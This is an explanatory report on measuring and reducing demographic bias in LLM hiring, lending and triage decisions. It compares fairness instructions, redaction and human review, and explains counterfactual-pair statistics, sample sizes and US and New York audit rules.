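# Reducing demographic bias in LLM decisions with fairness instructions, removal of demographic markers, and human review

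## Demographic bias in LLM decisions and three ways to reduce it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Organisations use LLMs to help decide which job applicants to interview and which borrowers to approve, and researchers are testing them on medical triage, which means deciding which patients need care first. These decisions are demographically biased when a person's race, gender, age or similar attribute changes the outcome and should not. The evidence for this bias is a disparity, which is a difference in a model's outputs between demographic groups, or between two versions of a case that differ only in what they reveal about the person's group.

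The words "should not" bring in a standard from outside the model. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models to agree or disagree with statements about work. All ten preferred female managers to male ones, older workers to younger ones, and remote work to the office. Only the first two preferences count as possible bias on their account, because equal-employment law protects gender and age, and no comparable norm covers remote work. (These were stated opinions. None of the models was choosing between candidates.)

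Employers mostly use automated tools early in recruitment, before an applicant has met anyone. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank CVs or mark interview answers, and report that many employers had not fully assessed whether the results were biased. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many were probably letting software decide with no meaningful human involvement. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their US professional association, 39% reported AI in their HR function and 27% reported it in recruiting. In finance, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of surveyed firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling,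 and that about two-thirds of firms were not monitoring their AI for bias. Both surveys count AI of every kind, so they give only an upper limit on how many respondents let an LLM decide.

### One screener, and where each measure acts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built a very simple hiring screener. The model receives two messages. The first is a fixed instruction to act as an HR hiring manager, decide whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen, and answer only yes or no. The second contains a real job posting and a fictitious candidate's profile, with name, age, education and employment history. In a working system, other software would then use the model's answer to book the call or send the rejection.

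To test the screener, the researchers submitted each profile twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among White Americans. Two versions of a case that differ only in demographic markers are called a counterfactual pair. A demographic marker is anything in the input that states or signals a person's group.

Someone who wants to reduce the disparity in this screener can intervene at three points. The cheapest is the first message. A fairness instruction is a sentence or paragraph there that tells the model not to let demographic attributes affect its decision. The model still reads the name, so everything depends on whether the instruction changes how the model processes it. (An organisation that runs the model itself can try activation editing as well, which means changing the model's internal numerical state during a run so that it carries less information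 about a group.)

Redaction changes the second message by using software to remove or neutralise the name and other demographic markers before the model sees the profile. This prevents the model from reacting to a removed name, but it can still react to other details in the profile that point to the same group.

The last option, human review, uses a routing rule to send some cases, such as narrow rejections, to a person who decides instead of the model. Both messages stay the same and the model is as biased as before, so outcomes improve only if the rule selects cases where bias mattered and the reviewer decides them better. Residual bias is the disparity that remains after any of these measures.

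### Markers, proxies and neutral rules

Some markers state a person's group outright, such as an age or the pronouns "she/her". Others, called proxies, signal it indirectly. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, show how many markers an ordinary résumé can hold. They completed 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve versions each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, but kept work history, education and skills the same. Even the obvious markers indicate more than one thing, since a name also hints at income and citizenship, and "Mrs." reveals marital status.

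Redaction is harder than it sounds because the remaining details can act as proxies for demographic markers. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore, none of which included a name. The models could still infer ethnicity from languages, and gender from hobbies and activities. Résumés with details associated with Chinese or Caucasian men did systematically better than those with details associated with Malay or Indian women.

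A second distinction is between disparate treatment, which means using a protected attribute in the decision itself, and disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes between groups (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025). A rule that appears neutral can still produce disparate impact. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine LLMs about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. They had removed names, locations and contact details, and their published sample prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to judge on protected attributes. They counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American or Alaska Native candidates, so the lower rate was 77% of the higher. Under a US rule of thumb,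 a ratio below 80% signals possible disparate impact, and eight of the nine models fell below that level on this comparison.

Those figures do not establish that any model reacted to race, because real candidates differ in experience and education as well as in group. Counterfactual pairs are designed to rule out those other differences. The two legal ideas also overlap when an LLM is involved. A model that can infer group membership from someone's dialect can use that attribute even if nobody supplies it, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) argues that this may raise disparate-treatment concerns in regulated areas such as lending. The paper also points out that where creditworthiness differs between groups, the features that predict it will often carry information about the group, so removing every proxy would remove much of what a lender legitimately wants to know. Testing for both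 kinds of discrimination seems unavoidable.

### Which group does a model favour?

Some early results resembled the discrimination that field experiments have found among human employers. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. They added names to more than 500 résumés, took the closest 10% for each job, and checked whether the groups appeared equally often. The models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

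Later tests of chat models often find the opposite. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 Black–White pairs through each of 14 models. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-associated names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. On gender, the 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that successive rounds of training after the initial learning from text pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, and a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a difference between generations.

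The vintage of the model cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can lean in opposite directions. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, also used GPT-3.5, and asked it to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than comparable men. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would have had a 1.7-point better chance than comparable White men, and Black men a 1.4-point worse one. So a model that favoured men when it answered yes or no favoured women when it gave a score. (OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for part of this.)

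GPT-4o-mini also favoured women in one task and men in another. In the yes-or-no audit it favoured women by 1.85 points. When Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate a salary, it gave the male version of a résumé $899 more on average, and all five of their models gave men more. Some of that gap comes from the descriptive words. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the total. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire women as men, but recommended paying women less than otherwise identical men, in some cases about 89 cents on the dollar. An employer who tested only the interview decision would miss the bias against women in pay.

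The form of the question can matter in the same way. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, found that GPT-4o-mini scored résumés almost identically across five racial groups. When it ranked five résumés against each other, however, Black candidates had an average rank of 1.7 and Native American candidates 4.3, where 1 is best. The ranked résumés came from different originals, so some of the difference may reflect their quality. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a more careful test and found much smaller differences. They asked five current models to rate, rank and make yes-or-no decisions on hiring, lending and triage cases. Of 36 planned comparisons between groups, none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, as large as any demographic effect they measured.

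This result does not rule out bias, because names were the only marker, the prompts were minimal, and each domain had just 12 underlying cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found little or no average bias when models had a clear job description to match against, but cautions that such a result does not make a model neutral. Together with the small gaps that Gao and colleagues found for the models released in 2026, these findings suggest that a name alone, in a bare prompt, now moves a hiring decision by a point or two at most. Fuller prompts may produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The wording of the job advert can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open-weight models answered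 as job seekers, and Black personas reported the least interest in adverts with subtly exclusionary wording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work and identifies task framing and gendered language in job descriptions as likely reasons why studies of gender disagree.

The results also depend on which names are used. Wilson and Caliskan first picked White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly the ratio of the two populations. When they matched the names for frequency instead, the same models, given the same résumés and jobs, favored Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Part of the apparent response to race may therefore have been a response to how common a name is. The headline figure of 85% is best treated as specific to one set of names and three retrieval models.

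An average can also hide differences in how a model reads the rest of the profile. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project. First names that signalled gender or ethnicity made little difference to the ratings on average, but the model weighed the same qualifications differently depending on the gender or ethnicity signalled.

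Finally, whether a group appears favoured depends on what its scores are compared with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one model's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised another model's rating of a well-qualified one. Wen and colleagues saw something similar with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored the unaltered résumés at 4.76 on average and every racial version between 4.40 and 4.50. The racial versions therefore scored up to 0.36 points below the originals but differed from one another by at most 0.10. Only the difference between groups shows whether one applicant has an advantage over another, though the gap from the originals is a reason not to mix redacted and unredacted résumés in the same pool.

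If a model already favours Black applicants, a correction designed for a model that penalises them, such as an instruction to give minority candidates the benefit of the doubt, would widen the disparity. Choosing a correction therefore requires testing which group the bias favours with the actual model, prompt and output in use.

### Why less bias is not enough

A screener can have no demographic disparity and still make bad decisions, for example by rejecting everyone. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini both had a race gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the first accepted 13% of candidates and the second 78%, for the same postings and profiles. At least one of them would serve a given employer badly, and the employer couldn't tell which from the disparity figure.

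Each measure can have drawbacks. A fairness instruction may make a model more lenient or more severe with everyone. Redaction can remove job-relevant details, such as a language the applicant speaks or membership in a professional society. Human review takes time, and the ICO observed a tension between using tools for efficiency and having a person meaningfully involved in every decision. Evaluating a mitigation therefore requires measuring both bias and how well the decisions select the intended people, using the same cases before and after the mitigation is applied.

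Greater accuracy need not mean less equal selection rates. Anzenberg and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing. They counted candidates as successful if they had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. The nine LLMs they tested scored between 0.74 and 0.77, while the lowest racial group's selection rate ranged from 64% to 81% of the highest group's. There was no sign that the more accurate models had less equal selection rates. A purpose-built model owned by the researchers' employer, Eightfold, reached 0.85 and 96%, but that comparison needs to be repeated independently. The accuracy figures also share a weakness with almost any such figure in hiring, because where past hiring decisions were biased, a model scores better by copying them.

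## Measuring the disparity before and after a change

To find out whether a mitigation works, an organisation runs the same test on its system with and without the mitigation. It first takes a set of cases and turns each into a counterfactual pair. It then runs some inputs through the model twice, unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary anyway. Finally, it runs the pairs and calculates the disparity with its margin of error.

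### Cases and pairs

The cases should come from the organisation's own files where possible, because the size of a disparity depends on who applies and on how many applicants the model accepts. If nobody has used the system yet, invented cases can serve instead. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 96 templates for yes-or-no decisions about a person, from job offers to parole, with blanks for age, race and gender. They read all 96 and kept 70. They rejected templates about children, for example, because software filling in the blanks would have produced a 90-year-old child. Real cases need the same check, since some, such as a case about a pregnant patient, stop making sense when the gender changes.

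The two versions of a case must differ only where the tester intends, and the model must be able to notice the difference. Keita and colleagues used an automatic check that rejected any other difference between the twelve versions of a résumé. They also drew on large pools of names, with no full name on more than 12 résumés, so that a quirk of one name could not be mistaken for an effect of race. Then they asked four models which group each version was meant to represent. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They were right only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing "White" and "Black" résumés in that data is therefore closer to comparing résumés without a noticeable racial marker to résumés with one. Asking the model to identify the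 groups takes little effort and is worth doing for any set of pairs.

### The noise floor

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. Most systems choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, answers sometimes change from run to run. The noise floor is the flip rate when the model gets the same input twice. If demographic markers had no effect, counterfactual pairs would still flip at about this rate.

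In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of five models on emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 500 cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero. The assigned urgency changed between runs in two cases (0.4%). With so few changes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%. The result also applies to only one model, so every model under test needs its own check.

Repeating identical inputs cannot show whether a model reacts to any change of wording. An additional control is to swap a name for another from the same gender and ethnic group. If decisions flip as often in these placebo pairs as in the real ones, the model is sensitive to names in general and the test provides no evidence about gender or race. All of these runs should use the live system's settings and a fixed, dated version of the model, so that a provider update cannot change the results halfway through.

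### Counting the flips

Suppose an employer runs 1,000 pairs of applications through a yes-or-no screener. Each pair contains a woman's version and a man's version of the same application. The screener gives the following answers.

| | Man accepted | Man rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Woman accepted | 400 | 40 |
| Woman rejected | 80 | 480 |

In 880 pairs both versions receive the same decision. The other 120 are flips, 80 of them against the woman and 40 against the man. Three measures come straight from those counts:

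flip rate = (flips against women + flips against men) / pairs = 120 / 1,000 = 12%

directional ratio = flips against women / flips against men = 80 / 40 = 2

net gap = (flips against women − flips against men) / pairs = 40 / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

The net gap is also the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 48% for men and 44% for women. Dividing one rate by the other gives a fourth measure:

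selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate = 44 / 48 = 0.92

Each figure needs a confidence interval, meaning a range of values compatible with the data. One way to get it is the bootstrap, which involves drawing 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculating the measure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For large samples the standard formulas give much the same answer. In the example the flip rate is 12% with an interval of 10% to 14%, the directional ratio is 2 (1.4 to 2.9), and the net gap is 4 points (1.9 to 6.1). McNemar's test can be used to check whether the flips favor one direction. It leaves out the 880 pairs that agree and compares the 120 flips with fair coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 40 would come up by chance less than once in 2,000 tries,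 so this screener disadvantages women.

The flip rate and the directional ratio can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. Across 1,000 pairs, a model with 200 flips against women and 200 against men has a flip rate of 40% and no net gap. A model with 20 flips against women and 2 against men has a flip rate of 2.2%, but a ratio of 10 and a gap of 1.8 points. The triage audit found both patterns. Nemotron 3 Super changed its decision in 43.8% of pairs with a ratio of 0.92, close to balance, while DeepSeek V3.1 changed its decision in 12.0% and gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man.

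A high flip rate is a problem even if neither sex loses out overall. If the name or gender on the form changes the decision in four cases out of ten, the decisions are arbitrary for the people concerned. But a flip rate alone can't establish that the name or gender was responsible, because a model may also decide differently when given the same input twice. Young and Matthews tested for this only on Gemini, so it may account for some of Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate.

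The directional ratio is unreliable when flips are rare. Three flips in one direction and one in the other give a ratio of 3, but so few flips are almost no evidence of a disparity. If there are no flips against men, the ratio is undefined.

### The discrimination score and why it uses log-odds

Counting flips throws information away. A model that is 90% inclined to accept the man and 60% inclined to accept the woman says yes to both at temperature zero, and the pair counts as equal treatment. The discrimination score picks up the difference by using the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it answers. For each case the tester calculates

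log-odds = ln( p(yes) / p(no) )

and then

discrimination score = average log-odds for the group − average log-odds for the baseline person, over the same cases

Zero means no measured difference, and a negative score means the group does worse than the baseline. Tamkin and colleagues used a 60-year-old white man as the baseline, choosing the age for statistical convenience. They estimated the scores with a regression that allowed the effect to vary between kinds of decision, and found that simple subtraction gave very similar results. In their tests of Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, women, non-binary people and non-white people had positive scores, and people over 60 had negative scores. The race effects were smaller when only a name indicated race.

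Log-odds are used because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If a model would accept the baseline person with probability 0.95, a preference for another group can add at most 5 percentage points, though the same preference might add 20 in a borderline case. Averaging the raw probabilities would therefore understate favouritism in any set of cases where the model's answer is nearly always yes (a ceiling effect) and understate disadvantage where it is nearly always no (a floor effect). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a score of +1.0 counts as the same shift whether it raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 or from 0.95 to 0.98.

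The measure has a weakness for anyone who answers for outcomes: applicants care about the decision, and a change in probability from 0.95 to 0.98 alters hardly any decisions. It therefore works best as an early warning. It can show a preference that changes no decisions today but would if the employer raised its standards and more applicants became borderline. It also requires the model's probabilities, which not every provider supplies. For outputs that are already numbers, such as a score out of 100 or a suggested salary, the average difference within pairs is enough.

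### Repeating the test with the mitigation in place

Only the mitigation should change between the two runs, so the cases, model version and settings stay the same. The tester records accuracy and the overall acceptance rate in both runs, along with the disparity. If someone tried several wordings of a fairness instruction and picked the one with the smallest gap, the final test needs fresh cases, because that wording's small gap on the old cases may have been due to chance.

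Suppose a mitigation cuts the flips in the 1,000 pairs to 60, with 40 against women and 20 against men. The flip rate has halved to 6% and the net gap to 2 points, but the directional ratio is still 2. Suppose a different mitigation only makes the model more erratic, adding 40 flips in each direction for a total of 120 against women and 80 against men. The flip rate rises to 20% and the net gap stays at 4 points, but the ratio falls to 1.5. Anyone looking only at the ratio would choose the second mitigation, even though it helps nobody. The net gap is a better guide to whether a group is at a disadvantage, and the flip rate shows how many individual decisions are unstable.

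The improvement needs its own confidence interval. A gap can lose statistical significance without shrinking much, so a significant gap before the change and a non-significant one after it don't show that the gap has gone. The sound method scores each pair in both runs as +1 for a flip against the woman, −1 for a flip against the man and 0 otherwise, then subtracts each pair's second score from its first. In the example the gap fell by 2 points. If the 60 remaining flips are all among the original 120, the interval for that fall is roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is real progress. If the flips in the two runs are unrelated, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 points, and the mitigation may have had no effect.

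### How many pairs are enough?

The gaps worth finding are often small. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found in recent models were about that size.

The number of pairs depends on the gap and on the flip rate, because flips in both directions are the noise against which the gap has to show. For the usual standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists), a good approximation is

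pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / (net gap)²

with both quantities written as fractions, so that 2 points is 0.02.

| Flip rate | Pairs to detect a 2-point gap | Pairs to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,900 |
| 12% | 2,400 | 9,400 |
| 40% | 7,900 | 31,400 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. The 1,000 pairs in the example were enough to detect a gap of 4 points, which needs about 600, but would probably have missed a gap of 1 point. Pairing still greatly reduces the sample needed. With separate applicants and acceptance rates near 46%, detecting a 2-point gap would take almost 10,000 women and 10,000 men. Comparing two runs takes more pairs than a single test. If both runs have a 12% flip rate, detecting a 2-point fall in the gap takes about 4,700 pairs in the worst case, where the flips in the two runs are unrelated.

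These figures count distinct cases. Twelve versions of one résumé share a work history, so a model's answers to them are correlated. Keita and colleagues therefore treat the candidate as the unit of analysis. They also ran a side experiment that produced 784 salary estimates from GPT-4o-mini, but it used only eight résumés, so the large number of outputs revealed little. The estimated effect of a man's name and pronouns was +$63, with an interval from −$563 to +$729, which is compatible with a sizeable advantage for either sex. Running each version several times and averaging the answers reduces the model's own noise, but eight résumés are still too few to represent an applicant pool.

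### What pair tests miss

A model can treat every pair identically and still produce very unequal results, because real groups differ in more than their markers. For example, a screener might accept all qualified applicants with no gap in their employment history and reject everyone else. Of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 500 of each are qualified, and among the qualified, 30% of the women and 10% of the men have such a gap. Changing the name on an application never changes the decision, so the flip rate is zero. Yet the screener accepts 350 women and 450 men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.78. Its error rates also differ, since it wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. Measuring those error rates requires real applicants and some knowledge of who was qualified, which employers rarely have for the people they rejected.

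A model can also do reasonably well on a standard group test and still treat patients differently because of their sex. Young and Matthews found that female and male patients whom DeepSeek placed at the same urgency level were later admitted to hospital at similar rates. Yet in otherwise identical cases, the same model gave women the less urgent rating about twice as often as men.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to bring the two kinds of test together. They generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary between groups roughly as they do in the workforce. They then split the effect of a protected attribute on a résumé's score into parts:

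total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. The distinction matters in US law, where an employer may be able to justify a disparity that comes from job-related qualifications but not one that comes from a proxy. Separating the two also reveals effects that cancel out. If a group gains 3 points through its qualifications and loses 3 through its names and home states, average scores are equal and an ordinary comparison shows no disparity. Yu and colleagues tested eight models and identified five patterns of discrimination that overall measures failed to capture. The method depends on someone deciding what counts as a qualification, and they accept that other classifications are possible.

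### The four-fifths guideline and New York's bias audits

Regulators have mostly relied on group outcomes. The 80% rule of thumb for selection-rate ratios comes from the four-fifths guideline in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which applies to real applicants grouped by race, sex or ethnicity. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

The guideline is a reasonable first check on outcomes, but a poor test of whether a model reacts to a name. The screener with 80 flips against women and 40 against men passes at 0.92, although the pairs leave little doubt that it disadvantages women. If the employer became much more selective and the model accepted both versions in only 40 pairs instead of 400, with the same 120 flips, men's acceptance rate would be 12% and women's 8%. The gap would still be 4 points, but the ratio would be 0.67 and the screener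 would fail. The screener that penalises employment gaps also fails, at 0.78, even though it has no flips.

The four-fifths rule may soon stop being federal guidance. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. The department objected that the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes whatever their intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate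 Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review.

Rescission would not remove the legal risk. The National Law Review article points out that disparate-impact liability is in the statute itself, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it. Employers would, however, lose the agency's official method for showing that a selection procedure is job-related. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) also advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates.

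New York City's Local Law 144 requires a similar calculation. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, "selected" means scoring above the median. The law sets no passing threshold. It also doesn't require tests with counterfactual pairs, so an employer can comply without learning whether a candidate's name affects its model's output.

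The law remains in effect, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed it among employers' obligations in August 2026, but enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, while the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency's reviews of the bias audits were also inadequate, and the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. For now, a published audit summary is weak evidence that a hiring tool treats people equally.

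## Writing a fairness instruction and testing its wording

A fairness instruction can only weaken a demographic marker's effect on the answer, not remove the marker. How well this works varies with the wording, the model and the task.

### Five kinds of wording

Tamkin and colleagues tried wordings of five kinds on Claude 2.0, and most later instructions resemble one of them.

| Kind | Gist of the instruction | What it asks of the model |
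|---|---|---|
| Plea | It matters to me that race, gender and age don't affect this | Give the markers no weight |
| Legal statement | Discriminating for or against any group would get us into legal trouble | Give the markers no weight in either direction |
| Imagined redaction | Decide as you would if someone had removed the protected characteristics | Estimate its answer to a prompt it has not received |
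| Ban on affirmative action | I don't support affirmative action, so leave it out of this | Do not favour disadvantaged groups |
| Reasoning first | Think about how to avoid bias and stereotypes, then answer | Write about bias before deciding |

A model could interpret a plea as a warning only against penalising minority applicants and go on favouring them. The legal statement removes that ambiguity by explicitly naming discrimination both against and in favour of them.

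Imagined redaction is the most demanding request, because the model has to work out what it would have answered without information it already has. People, too, tend to misjudge what they would have thought before they learned a fact. Tamkin and colleagues' version also told the model that using protected characteristics was illegal, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two ideas.

The ban on affirmative action makes sense for a model that favours minority applicants, but does nothing to stop a model from penalising them. One of the reasoning prompts has a similar weakness, because it told Claude that its own biases tended to favour historically disadvantaged groups. That was roughly true of Claude 2.0 on race and gender, but the same sentence could do harm in a model that is biased against those groups.

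### What the wordings did to Claude 2.0

The 2023 test is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies reuse its cases and its measure. Tamkin and colleagues filled each decision scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups:

70 scenarios × 9 ages × 3 genders × 5 races = 9,450 questions

A second set gave the person's age and a name, such as Jalen Washington, instead of stating their race and gender. With names, the bias in favour of Black subjects was no longer statistically significant. The choice of names may partly explain this, since human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended group.

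The legal statement, imagined redaction and a longer text that combined them worked best. They often brought the discrimination score close to zero, while the other wordings had more moderate effects. With either the legal statement or imagined redaction, the average score was about 0.15, and the answers correlated at about 0.92 with Claude's original ones.

A score is easier to judge as a probability. If the baseline person has a 50% chance of a yes, then

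chance for the other group = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0.15 raises a 50% probability to 53.7%, and a score of 1.0 raises it to 73%. The remaining bias was therefore just under 4 percentage points in a borderline case, and less where the answer was already nearly certain. But 0.15 is an average over seven attributes, including age, for which Claude's original score was negative. In a plain average, a remaining penalty for older people can offset a remaining advantage for another group.

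The correlation compares the answers with and without the instruction, on a scale where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. A value of 0.92 shows that the instruction didn't remove bias by crudely giving everyone the same answer. It can't show that the decisions were good, because the scenarios have no correct answers. It also can't detect a change that affects everyone equally. If an instruction lowered the log-odds of a yes by 2 in every case, the correlation between the log-odds would still be 1, but an applicant's 70% chance of a yes would fall to 24%.

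All the versions of a scenario describe the same person apart from demographics, so much of the variation in the answers probably comes from differences between scenarios, such as a merchandise return and a parole request. If so, an employer also can't learn much from a high correlation about whether the model can still tell a strong applicant from a weak one for the same job.

Scores varied about as much across writing styles as across instructions. They were larger when the question was emotional and smaller when it was a formal bulleted list. Anyone testing a fairness instruction might also try a plainer case format.

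Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, later found faults in the 70 scenarios and discarded five. In two of those, a yes was bad for the person, for example because it meant suspending their account. They also found that the text sometimes changed along with the demographics, because a language model had filled in the blanks. For example, one description of a Black military recruit included a reservation about her youth that was missing from the white recruit's description. Some of the measured bias may have come from such differences.

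Seventy scenarios are also a small sample. *Compared to What?* (2026) ran them on two other models. On the larger one, changing the stated race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 effects, including this one, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Since an effect as large as 1.00 was not significant, 70 scenarios are probably too few to distinguish two wordings whose scores differ by a few tenths.

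### Does the model decide as if it had not known?

Correlation with the original answers is a questionable measure when those answers are biased. Christian and Mazor used a better baseline, the model's answer to a case that actually had no race or gender in it. They rewrote 65 of the scenarios using strict templates, with versions for eight combinations of race and gender plus a neutral one, and gave them to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average difference in log-odds between each model's answers and its own answers to the neutral version.

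| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the neutral ones, and imagined redaction moved them furthest. Yet the same instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. Both results are possible because an instruction can shift everyone's answers together. Suppose a model's log-odds of a yes are 0 for the neutral version, 1.0 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. An instruction that raises the woman's and man's log-odds to 3.0 closes the gap between them, but the model then answers yes for almost everyone. In the experiment, the instruction to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to answer yes than they were in the neutral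 case.

These distances may overstate the practical effect, since a large change in log-odds can alter few decisions. They still make imagined redaction look much less attractive than it did in 2023. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Tamkin and colleagues used longer wording and a measure that could not detect a general shift. When Christian and Mazor instead gave the model the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the neutral version, the model mostly adopted that answer. Redacting the case with software, when possible, is more reliable than asking the model to imagine the redaction.

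### Tests in lending

The most encouraging result for a simple instruction comes from a study of mortgage decisions, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real US loan applications and made six versions of each, with the applicant labelled Black or white and given one of three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Then they repeated all 6,000 requests, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. In a separate test, they told the model to comply with fair-lending law.

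| Instruction | Approval gap against Black applicants | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Use no bias | about 0 | 0.14 points |
| Comply with fair-lending law | about 2.5 points | about 0.25 points |

The plain sentence removed the approval gap at every credit score level but only about 60% of the gap in interest rates, so an auditor who checked only approvals would have missed the remaining 0.14 percentage points. On the average loan of $334,000, that difference would cost a Black borrower roughly $10,000 over 30 years.

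The legal wording did worse here, though a legal statement was among the best for Claude 2.0. Bowen and colleagues had expected that naming statutes might work less well because the phrasing is detached from the decision. The statement used with Claude explained what the law forbade, which may matter more than mentioning the law. The sentence's position may also have affected the result, and the experiment did not separate position from wording.

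As a side effect, the instruction lowered white applicants' interest rates by 0.11 points on average, and the model gave credit scores slightly less weight when it set those rates. A lender would have to check whether the lower rates still covered the risk. Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction on one model, with race stated outright, so it might work differently when the only marker is a name or an address.

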